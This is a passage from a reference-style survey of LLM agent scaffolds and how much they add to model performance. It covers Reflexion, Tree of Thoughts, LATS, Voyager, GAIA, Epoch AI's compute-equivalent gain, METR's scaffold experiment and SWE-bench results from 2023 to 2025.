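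*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of ReAct's gains. Based on experiments in ALFWorld, it attributes them to close similarity between the worked examples and the task, not to alternating thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could affect performance. The original prompts did use examples of the same type of household task as the test, which gives the objection some support. But the version without thoughts used the same example tasks, so similar tasks alone can't explain why it did worse in the original experiment. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to new kinds of work, for which nobody has written similar examples.

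### Reflexion and the limits of self-correction

Reflexion lets an agent try again after it fails. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may be a set of software tests, a simple rule or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.
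4. The scaffold saves this account, starts the task again and includes the account in the new prompt.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched six drawers, found a mug on a desk, and then looked for the lamp in the wrong place. After failing, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt.

The main result was on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, where GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote a solution and up to six tests, which the scaffold ran. The agent did not see the benchmark's own tests, which were used only for the final score. The gain still depended on feedback from running code, and on the quality of GPT-4's tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the method lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Solutions that passed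 GPT-4's tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent more often stopped early with a faulty program.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Written reflections but no tests | 52% |
| Tests but no written reflections | 60% |
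| Both | 68% |

A difference of eight points is only four problems, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little. Without tests, the score fell to 52% because the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked. It kept editing correct programs and broke some of them.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes their answers got worse. This is a serious problem for a scaffold like Auto-GPT, which relied on the model to judge whether each result was good enough. If the model can't recognise its own mistakes, asking it to look for them may use more compute without improving the answer.

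Some of Reflexion's other gains required feedback that users could not normally give, because they would not know the correct answer. On HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it matched. With this help, GPT-4 running ReAct improved from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. Since the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, its score could not fall. Retrying without reflections fixed none of the failures, so the reflections contributed to the gain.

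ALFWorld was a more realistic test. A simple rule made an agent built on GPT-3 reflect when it repeated itself or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of retries. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended 22 points lower.

Reflexion did not help a weak open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. It also failed on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

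### Tree of Thoughts and Language Agent Tree Search

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A model that writes its solution from left to right can make a correct answer impossible within the first few words. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step.

Tree of Thoughts replaces the single line of reasoning with a search. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used it on the Game of 24 as follows:

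1. GPT-4 proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold collects three ratings for each.
3. The scaffold keeps the five most promising candidates and drops the others.
4. GPT-4 proposes next steps from those five, and the process repeats until three steps are complete.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with the Tree of Thoughts search. A single chain of thought is a weak baseline because the search calls the model many times, and Epoch AI notes how much inference compute it uses. The team also tried 100 chains of thought per game and counted a game as solved if any of them was right, which gave 49%. That count assumes a perfect checker, which Tree of Thoughts did not have, but a few lines of code can check an equation in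 this game. Repetition and a checker could therefore account for 45 of the 70 percentage points gained, leaving 25 for the search.

The gain also depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, solved 3% of the games with chain of thought and 19% with Tree of Thoughts. The newer model therefore scored one percentage point higher with chain of thought and 55 points higher with Tree of Thoughts.

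Tree of Thoughts also helped with small crosswords, where GPT-4 got 60% of words right instead of 15.6%. When the team prevented the scaffold from going back to earlier positions, the score dropped to 20%. The gains were smaller on more ordinary tasks. A simple version raised GPT-4 from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. In a writing task, Tree of Thoughts was rated 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, while GPT-4 got 7.67 by simply revising an ordinary draft. The team had chosen its puzzles because GPT-4 found them hard, so the 70-point gain shows what search can do on a suitable problem but is a poor guide to its general effect.

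Judging was probably easier than solving in the Game of 24, which would explain why GPT-4 could judge its own work successfully there despite what Huang and colleagues found. It could correctly reject 1, 2 and 3 as too small to make 24, even if it would have struggled to find a solution from more promising numbers. Its judgements were less reliable in the crosswords, where it sometimes rejected correct answers because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum" that it treated as a typing error.

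*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) extends the search to agents that act. From a given point in a task, the scaffold tries several actions, observes what happens, and has the model score the results and reflect on failures. Monte Carlo tree search then chooses which branch to try next, balancing branches that have done well against those it has hardly explored. Unlike Tree of Thoughts, the search can use real results, such as whether a program passes its tests. But the scaffold must be able to return to an earlier point, which is easy in a programming problem but impossible after an agent has sent an email.

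Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search both make many calls to the model, so a fair test would allow a simpler method a similar number. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison. It tested elaborate coding agents, including these two, against baselines that ran the model again when its program failed a test. On HumanEval, the baselines were about as accurate and cost less. This differs from the result on the 50 Rust problems, where tests without reflections had brought no improvement, but the problems and tests were different. The HumanEval result still weakens the case for the elaborate designs considerably, because a developer could get most of the gain on that benchmark by testing each program and retrying after a failure.

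### Voyager's skill library

*Voyager* (2023), a Minecraft agent, kept what it learned from one task to the next. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the character's items and location, then wrote a short program to do it. The scaffold ran the program in the game and returned any errors, and GPT-4 revised the program until another call to GPT-4 judged the task complete. The scaffold then saved the program in a library so that later programs could call it. For example, a program for making a pickaxe could use an earlier one for gathering wood.

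The agent acquired new skills this way without any change to GPT-4's weights, and it could use the library for unfamiliar tasks in a newly generated world. In tests, it discovered far fewer kinds of item without the step that proposed tasks or without the step that checked for success. The same happened when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4.

Such tests show that the parts of a design depend on each other, but not that the whole design is better than a simpler one built without those parts from the start, which is what Habryka doubted. Minecraft was also a favourable setting, because programs could control the character and an agent could fail often with little consequence.

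### GAIA: an early test on general tasks

Most of these results come from benchmarks that each method's developers selected or sometimes invented. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) offered a broader check, with 466 questions that are simple for people but require several skills, such as browsing the web and reading images or spreadsheets. According to *AIOS* (2024), a description of a later agent system, Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 questions five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions longer sequences of steps.

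People answered 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 with plugins, which gave it access to outside services, managed 15%. *Eliza* (2025), which presents another agent system, lists scores by level for GPT-4 alone and for Auto-GPT:

| GAIA score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.68% | 1.89% | 0% | 4% |
| Auto-GPT | 15.05% | 0.63% | 0% | 5% |

Auto-GPT did somewhat better on the easiest questions and worse on Level 2, where planning should have mattered more. But the Level 2 scores are tiny, since 0.63% is one correct answer in about 159 and 1.89% is three. On average, Auto-GPT added about one percentage point. Plugins seem to have added more, but the comparison is rough because the 15% comes from a different report of the results and may cover a different set of questions.

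One of GAIA's six authors worked at Auto-GPT, so it is hard to dismiss the poor result as the work of hostile outsiders. By 2025, both the model and the scaffold had changed, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a score of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose scaffold.

### New information and rearranged text

The methods differ in how often they call on the model, and in whether they give it anything it did not produce itself:

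| Method | Attempts at each problem | Information from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One | None |
| Self-consistency | 40 in the main experiments | None |
| ReAct | One, with several actions | Wikipedia text, or responses from a game or website |
| Reflexion on HumanEval | Several | Results of tests that the model wrote |
| Reflexion on HotpotQA | Several | Whether the last answer was correct |
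| Tree of Thoughts | Many partial solutions | None |
| Language Agent Tree Search | Many | Results of actions, such as test results |
| Voyager | Several for each skill | Program errors and the state of the game |

A method that only rearranges the model's own text can give the model more computation, break a problem into steps it can manage, or pick the best of several answers, but it can't supply missing facts. Such methods help a great deal when the model can do every step but not all of them at once, as with GPT-4 in the Game of 24. The gain is small when the model already succeeds in one go, or when it can't do the steps at all, as with the smallest version of PaLM.

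Developers can also train a model to do this rearranging without a scaffold, and later training made special prompts for reasoning less valuable. Such ideas were therefore likely to be useful as separate scaffolds only for a short time, even if they were important when they appeared.

Even with more training, a model cannot read the results of a search or test that nobody has run. But the ReAct training experiment suggests that how well a model uses search and test results depends a lot on the model.

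Some tools only do what a strong model can already do. Wei and colleagues added a calculator to correct the arithmetic in models' reasoning. On one set of word problems, it raised the score of UL2, a weak model with 20 billion parameters, from 16.9% to 34.3%. The largest PaLM model went from 73.9% to 72.6% because it could already do the arithmetic.

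## The first attempts to compare scaffolding with model training, 2023 and 2024

The reported gains from methods such as chain of thought and ReAct don't show how those methods generally compare with a better model. Two groups tried to make that comparison. In the Epoch AI survey mentioned earlier, from December 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors converted published gains into equivalent amounts of training compute. In March 2024, METR ran its own agents on tasks it hadn't used to develop them. The survey's results suggest that techniques applied after pretraining are very powerful, but METR gained little by improving on a simple scaffold.

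### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI sorted the techniques into five overlapping types:

- **Tools:** teaching a model to use something new, such as a web browser.
- **Prompting:** changing the text that the model receives.
- **Scaffolding:** programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it, including agents.
- **Solution choice:** generating several answers and picking one.
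- **Data:** producing more or better examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small dataset.

The survey compares pretraining with everything that comes after it, and only part of that is scaffolding. Its data techniques change the model's weights, which prompting and scaffolding do not. Its tool techniques also change the weights, because developers trained the model to use each tool. Some methods of choosing a solution train a second model as the judge.

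To put such different techniques on one scale, Davidson and his co-authors converted each improvement into pretraining compute in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Apply the technique and measure the new score, *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute with which a model could reach *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

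The third step is the difficult one, since nobody trains a new model for the purpose. The survey estimates *C′* from the scores of existing models. In one of its cases, researchers had trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to math problems. They improved it by having people judge every step of a solution instead of checking only the final answer, and the score rose by about 8 points. Without that change, a model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 20 points cost a factor of 200, and 8 points cost

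200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 8, though the line rests on only two models.

Where possible, the survey gives a lower bound instead of fitting a line, by finding a smaller model that beats a larger one when only the smaller one uses the technique. For example, GPT-3.5 with Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on the HumanEval programming problems. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS is more than tenfold.

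Even this comparison depends on which GPT-4 score one uses. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a March 2024 draft by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, collected four published GPT-4 scores on HumanEval, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, far above the lowest of these and about equal to the highest. Epoch AI estimated that LATS increased inference 80-fold, but the LATS developers told Lifland and his co-authors that about 168-fold sounded right.

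### From no gain to more than 3,900

The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates. Inference cost is a multiple of the cost without the technique.

| Technique | Changes weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | About 2 on two benchmarks, more than 26 on another | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | No | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | Up to 10 |
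| LATS | No | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Yes | None in translation, more than 20 on facts and math | 1 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Trains a second model | More than 26 on math problems | 200 |
| InstructGPT (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) | Yes | None on many benchmarks, more than 3,900 at following instructions | 1 |

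Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least some benchmark, and many had one above 20. Summaries of the paper give different ranges. Epoch AI's web page gives 5 to 20 in its subtitle and 5 to 30 in its text. Gundlach and colleagues give 10 to 100 for some techniques, which is close to the paper's remark that such techniques can replace one or two orders of magnitude of pretraining. None of these ranges is specific to scaffolds.

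The figure of 3,900 is especially misleading outside its context. It multiplies a gain of more than 30 times from fine-tuning on examples by a further gain of more than 130 times from reinforcement learning. Both gains were measured by asking people which responses they preferred, and the reinforcement learning had trained the model to produce responses that people prefer. The figure also measures the effect of post-training, not of scaffolds.

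The survey gives no figure for most agents. A bare language model can't play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment, so there is no larger bare model to compare with an agent that can. Tree of Thoughts had too little data for an estimate. LATS is the only agent scaffold with a figure in the survey's summary table, so the survey is weak evidence about scaffolds, although it covers many techniques.

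The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on which models are compared. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about nine times the compute, which put the estimated gain from chain of thought at about 9. But the largest PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, so part of its extra compute was wasted, which inflated the estimate.

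An appendix repeats the calculation with models that probably didn't have this fault. It gives gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks, most of which involve little mathematics. On an eighth benchmark, Aqua, chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gives 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought had made the model much worse. The formula gives this result because the 175-billion-parameter model had scored below the 52-billion one, so the line meant to show the benefit of scaling sloped downwards.

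The survey estimated that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so 0.01% would be $5,000. These estimates support Herd and Fowler's expectation that individuals and small businesses could contribute, but they leave out labour. The improved verifier, for example, needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

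### Limits of the measure

A high compute-equivalent gain can mean either that a technique helps a lot or that extra compute helps very little. Lifland and colleagues set out to extend Epoch AI's analysis but came to think the measure had serious flaws for this reason. If larger models do worse on a task, as on Aqua, the gain could even be infinite, because no amount of compute would match the technique.

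They also argue that neither kind of improvement can always replace the other. A future GPT-6 without internet access would probably do worse than GPT-4 with access on tasks that require taking actions online. Conversely, no technique applied after pretraining would plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

The measure becomes vaguer as the gap in compute grows. If "more compute" means adding chips and changing nothing else, a model scaled up a thousandfold would be badly designed for its size, and almost any technique would look valuable by comparison. If developers may adjust the training as they scale, someone has to decide which adjustments count as new algorithms. Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work mostly study raw scores.

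The gain also depends on the size of the model. The smallest PaLM did slightly worse on GSM8K with chain of thought, so its gain was below 1, while the 62-billion-parameter model's was about 9. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares training algorithms, therefore treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. The measure has remained in use despite its problems. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a gain of about 10 on three science and mathematics benchmarks for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

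### Whether gains multiply

Suppose one technique improves performance as much as a 4-fold increase in compute would, and another as much as a 400-fold increase. Together they might match a 1,600-fold increase, or a much smaller one if they fix the same mistakes. Epoch AI expected diminishing returns from combining techniques but found few studies that tested them both separately and together.

Lifland and colleagues found one case, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, in which combining two techniques seemed to help more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 there, which they took as the effect of ten times more compute. On that scale, ReAct's gain of 9 points equals a factor of 4, LATS's 39 points a factor of 400, and the 49 points from combining them a factor of 1,848. Multiplying factors on this scale is the same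 as adding points, so the apparent surplus is the difference between 49 points and 48, on a single benchmark. The result does suggest that the two techniques overlapped very little there.

They expected more overlap in general. To estimate a total, they ranked the five types of technique by size and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

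*C*₀ is the largest of the five gains and *C*₄ the smallest. *M* runs from 0, where only the largest counts, to 1, where they all multiply in full. They set it at 0.6, which they call arbitrary. Applied to their own running totals for late 2023, the formula works out as follows:

| Type | Gain of the type | Exponent | Factor in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
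| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The product is about 45,000, compared with 860 million if the gains multiplied in full. Even 45,000 is hard to take literally, because GPT-4 used only about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Scaffolding contributes a factor of 2.3 because it ranks fourth, and it would have contributed 44 if it had ranked first, so the table doesn't show that scaffolding mattered little.

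Lifland and colleagues estimated that the total had grown about tenfold a year, but asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Setting *M* at 0.3 lowers the estimate to about fourfold, and setting it at 0.8 raises it to about fortyfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal Anthropic estimate of threefold a year for improvements made after pretraining, and puts the growth from larger and more efficient pretraining at more than tenfold. Together, these two figures imply that improvements after pretraining made up at most about a third of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and scaffolds account for only part of that third.

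### METR's experiment

METR did what the survey could not, which was to run the same model with and without improvements on tasks that nobody had used to develop them. It wanted to know how much safety margin evaluators should leave in case someone later made a model more capable, for example after stealing its weights. METR built four scaffolds, each more complex than the last:

| Scaffold | Main features |
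|---|---|
| Basic | A short prompt, with the bash command line and Python as the only tools |
| Chat | OpenAI's chat format, with its standard syntax for tool requests |
| All tools | Extra tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and vision, with better prompts and fewer points of failure |
| All tools with reward model | Eight possible actions at every step, from which a second model picks the best |

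The second model, called a reward model, was a copy of the agent's own model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The most elaborate version therefore includes some training and is not a pure scaffold, but the model that proposed the actions stayed the same.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included solving programming puzzles, repairing servers, copying a simple web game, training an image classifier, and attempting two easy hacking exercises. About 61% of the total weight went to question answering and reasoning tasks, including 49 questions from GAIA and 50 from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. Success rates had stopped rising by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have changed the results.

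METR tested three versions of GPT-4 in the basic scaffold. The pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then tested the June version in other scaffolds, and it completed 38% in the most elaborate one. OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points (calculated before rounding), about as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's changes to the scaffold added 8 points.

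The 8-point gain, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant, because each score had a margin of error of 6 points. If we treat those errors as independent, the gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points. The agents attempted the same tasks, so the range may be narrower, but the scaffold could still have been either useless or fairly helpful. Post-training multiplied the odds of success by about 8, and the scaffold multiplied them by about 1.4.

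METR never ran the pretrained model in the elaborate scaffolds. This leaves one combination in the grid described earlier untested, so we can't tell whether a good scaffold could have replaced some of the post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and expected that more work would narrow the 26-point gap.

METR also ran two public scaffolds with the same model, the August 2023 release of Auto-GPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, even after METR modified them to work with its system. LangChain's ReAct did very poorly until METR replaced its commands for running Python and bash with ones that handled long outputs better. This shows that a scaffold's minor details can lower performance by more than its main idea raises it. It doesn't show that reasoning between actions is useless, because METR's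 basic agent could also choose to take a reasoning step.

METR listed several reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks on which it expected its agents to perform differently, and it included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, had succeeded on part of them. These choices could exaggerate every difference between agents, including the one due to post-training. The estimates might also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR's *autonomy evals guide* repeats that someone with access to the weights could probably do significantly better. Tasks closer to dangerous activities might also leave more room for improvement, because OpenAI may not have optimised for them.

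### Why METR found a smaller gain

Part of the disagreement comes from the units, since METR's result is in points and Epoch AI's scale is in compute. If the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 was worth both 26 points and ten times the compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to 10^(8/26), or about twice the compute. The upper end of the plausible range, 16 points, is equivalent to about four times. This conversion is crude, because the compute figures are guesses and the two models also differed in post-training. Still, even the upper figure is below the fivefold gain that most techniques in the survey exceeded, so some of the disagreement remains after converting the units.

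The survey's numbers came mainly from the papers that introduced each technique. Researchers have a reason to publish the benchmarks on which their idea works well, and they may never publish a technique that doesn't work. Epoch AI acknowledged this bias. It also kept the highest gain when several pairs of models were available for the same benchmark, unless it had a specific reason to reject a pair. METR reported whatever its agents scored on held-out tasks, which is much closer to what a developer would see when using an agent for new work.

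METR also started from a stronger baseline than the survey did. The survey's estimate for chain of thought compares a model that reasons in writing to one that answers at once, and its estimate for LATS compares an agent to ordinary prompting. METR's basic agent could already reason, run programs and read the results over many steps, so the 8 points measure only the gain from further engineering, not the full value of having a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues similarly note that many of their scaffolds would have looked "comparatively amazing" against a baseline without tools.

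The two tests also had different rules. METR's tasks did not let an agent submit an answer, learn whether it was right and try again. METR left out Reflexion and LATS because they rely on such feedback, so its experiment doesn't contradict the gains their developers reported.

The remaining difference is that OpenAI had already trained the June 2023 model to follow instructions and use tools. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has had competent training of this kind. This finding counts against Herd's prediction of dramatic gains, at least for GPT-4 and the techniques METR tried. It favours Habryka's view that training would matter more than the scaffold, although METR measured OpenAI's post-training as a whole, not the end-to-end training he had in mind.

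Epoch AI had expected larger models to make new enhancements possible, because small models often can't use techniques that help large ones. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) instead reports that adding search trees, separate planners and teams of agents to a plain coding agent for machine-learning work helped little and often made results worse. It hypothesizes that developers now train models inside plain coding agents, so the models learn to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop without a scaffold to manage those steps. It also considers a simpler explanation, that a model good enough at using tools gains little from extra structure.

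## Repairing software on SWE-bench, 2023 to 2025

METR tested a handful of scaffolds on models from a single company. SWE-bench, the set of software problems, has a much larger public record. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 212 results on SWE-bench's two main leaderboards by September 2025. Most entries identify both the model and the scaffold, so we can look for one model tested in several scaffolds or several models tested in one.

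### Real issues and hidden tests

Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue, a bug report or change request, that a programmer resolved in an open-source Python project on GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to edit the files so that they pass two groups of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the first group, which fails without a fix and passes with one, shows whether the agent has resolved the issue. The second group, which passes both before and after the programmer's fix, shows whether the agent has broken something else.

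The agent never sees these tests. It can write and run its own, but unlike the Reflexion agent on HotpotQA, it can't find out that its submission was wrong and try again.

The full set has 2,294 issues from 12 projects. Lite is an easier subset of 300 that costs less to run. Verified, which OpenAI and the benchmark's developers released in August 2024, has 500 problems. To choose them, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 problems, three to each, and dropped any in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. This removed 68%. In one faulty problem, the issue was that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting. To pass, an agent had to make the library print a warning whose exact wording wasn't in the issue.

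The same agent gets very different scores on the three sets. GPT-4o in the scaffold Agentless resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored 1.96% on the full set. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) lists it at 3% on Lite and 4.4% on Verified. Comparing an early score on the full set with a later one on Verified could therefore show a doubling even if neither the model nor the scaffold had changed.

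### From retrieval to SWE-agent

Claude 2's score of 1.96% dates from October 2023, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, a page that tracks the benchmark. The scaffold used only retrieval. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue and pasted them into the prompt, then the model wrote the whole patch in one go. The model couldn't open files the search had missed, and it couldn't run the code.

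Members of the benchmark's team released SWE-agent in spring 2024. It lets the model work in a loop, in which the model can search the project, open a file, scroll through it about a hundred lines at a time, and replace a range of lines. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the scaffold rejects it and tells the model why. The developers designed these commands for models because they thought that a model, like a person, works better with an interface that suits it. With GPT-4, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full set, according to SWE-bench.

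Models of that period needed a lot of help from scaffolding. In its *Show HN* post (2025), the SWE-bench team recalled that building agents had been "all about working around tons of silly behavior" from the models, such as retrying exactly the same command after it failed.

The early entries on Verified form a small grid. Martinez and Franch give the median and the best score for each model's two entries, and the lower score follows by arithmetic:

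| Score on Verified | Retrieval | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| Claude 3 | 7.0% | 18.2% |

Switching from retrieval to SWE-agent added about 20 points to GPT-4's score and multiplied its odds of success by 10. For Claude 3, the switch added 11 points and multiplied the odds by 3. Claude 3 scored higher than GPT-4 with retrieval but lower with SWE-agent.

This is good evidence of an overhang in Christiano's sense. GPT-4 could already repair many of these bugs, but not with a scaffold that allowed only one reply. But the comparison doesn't show which part of SWE-agent was responsible for the improvement. The new scaffold let the model look for information, run programs, correct itself, make many more calls and use the special commands. Some of the 20 points probably came simply from running the model in a loop.

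OpenAI reported an even wider range for GPT-4 on Lite, from 2.7% with retrieval to 28.3% with CodeR, a system of several cooperating agents. It cited this range as a reason to keep retesting models after release, since outsiders might find better ways to use them.

### Agentless and its fixed pipeline

SWE-agent lets the model decide what to do next. In Agentless, people decided the order of the steps in advance:

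1. **Finding the fault.** The model picks suspicious files from a list of the project's contents, and then narrows the search to particular functions and lines.
2. **Writing patches.** The model writes many candidate patches for those places.
3. **Choosing one.** The scaffold runs tests on the candidates, including tests that the model wrote to reproduce the issue, and selects a patch partly by majority vote.

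SWE-bench (2025) describes it less as an agent than as a retrieval system that proposes many edits and picks the best, and adds that developers have to engineer the retrieval separately for each programming language.

Agentless's fixed pipeline worked well with 2024 models. When OpenAI ran GPT-4o in several open-source scaffolds on Verified, Agentless did best, at 33.2%. SWE-agent scored 23.2% with the same model in the survey cited earlier. Agentless's result counts against Habryka's 2023 claim that dividing a task into readable parts improved performance on almost nothing. But Agentless also generates many patches for each issue, so part of its advantage may come from using more compute at inference, as with self-consistency.

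The best GPT-4o entry on Verified, also from Agentless, reached 38.8%. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, using default or documented settings, so tuning or a later version of Agentless could explain the extra 5.6 points. A difference of this size between two scaffolds may therefore have little to do with their main ideas.

### Anthropic's minimal scaffold

Anthropic took the opposite approach when it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Its scaffold had a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggested steps, such as reproducing the error before editing anything, but the model could move between them freely. The loop continued until the model ended it or filled its context window.

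Anthropic said it wanted to give the model as much control as possible and keep the scaffold small. Agentless follows the same sequence of steps on every issue, even when its first guess about the bug's location is wrong. A model that controls the loop can look elsewhere if it detects the mistake. The need to detect mistakes is probably why this design suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than it would have suited the models of 2023.

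The upgraded model scored 49% on Verified, compared with 33% for the version released in June. This 16-point gain in four months is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's scores with its worst and best scaffolds. Anthropic tested its own models in a scaffold designed for the newer one, so the comparison may favour the upgrade somewhat.

A minimal scaffold can still require careful work. Anthropic spent much effort on the descriptions of the two tools. When the model made mistakes with file paths after changing directory, Anthropic made the editing tool accept only full paths. Like METR's repair of LangChain's commands, this was a minor engineering detail rather than an idea about how agents should think.

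### One short scaffold for every model

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, the short program described at the start of this reference. With Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 65% on Verified, against about 70% for more elaborate agents using the same model. The team then began running many models in it. According to SWE-bench, the team had originally been most interested in comparing language models, which was hard while every entry used a different scaffold.

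If a command's output is longer than 10,000 characters, mini-SWE-agent keeps only the beginning and the end. Each model gets at most 250 steps and $3 per problem. These limits seldom matter, because most successful runs end within 50 steps. GPT-5 gained little after about 30 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 stopped improving at around 100.

The mini-SWE-agent prompt does include some human expertise. It recommends finding the relevant files, writing a script that reproduces the issue, editing the code, rerunning the script and testing unusual cases. These steps are only advice, whereas Agentless builds a similar procedure into its program. A model that is bad at following advice, or at noticing when to depart from it, will therefore do worse with mini-SWE-agent.

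OpenLM, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 21.6% for GPT-4o, 58.4% for o3 and 65% for GPT-5 with this scaffold. For late 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported new results that SWE-bench published in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 75.8%. If the SWE-bench team used the second release of mini-SWE-agent, the comparison with earlier scores is slightly inexact.

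The table collects the main results by subset. The dates are those of the results, and some of the models are older.

| Date | Model | Scaffold | Subset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Retrieval | Full | 1.96% |
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 | SWE-agent | Full | 12.47% |
| By August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Full | 16% |
| By August 2024 | GPT-4 | Retrieval | Lite | 2.7% |
| By August 2024 | GPT-4 | CodeR | Lite | 28.3% |
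| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 | Retrieval | Verified | 2.8% |
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 | SWE-agent | Verified | 22.4% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic's minimal scaffold | Verified | 49% |
| By July 2025 | GPT-4o | Agentless, best entry | Verified | 38.8% |
| Mid-2025 | GPT-4o | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 21.6% |
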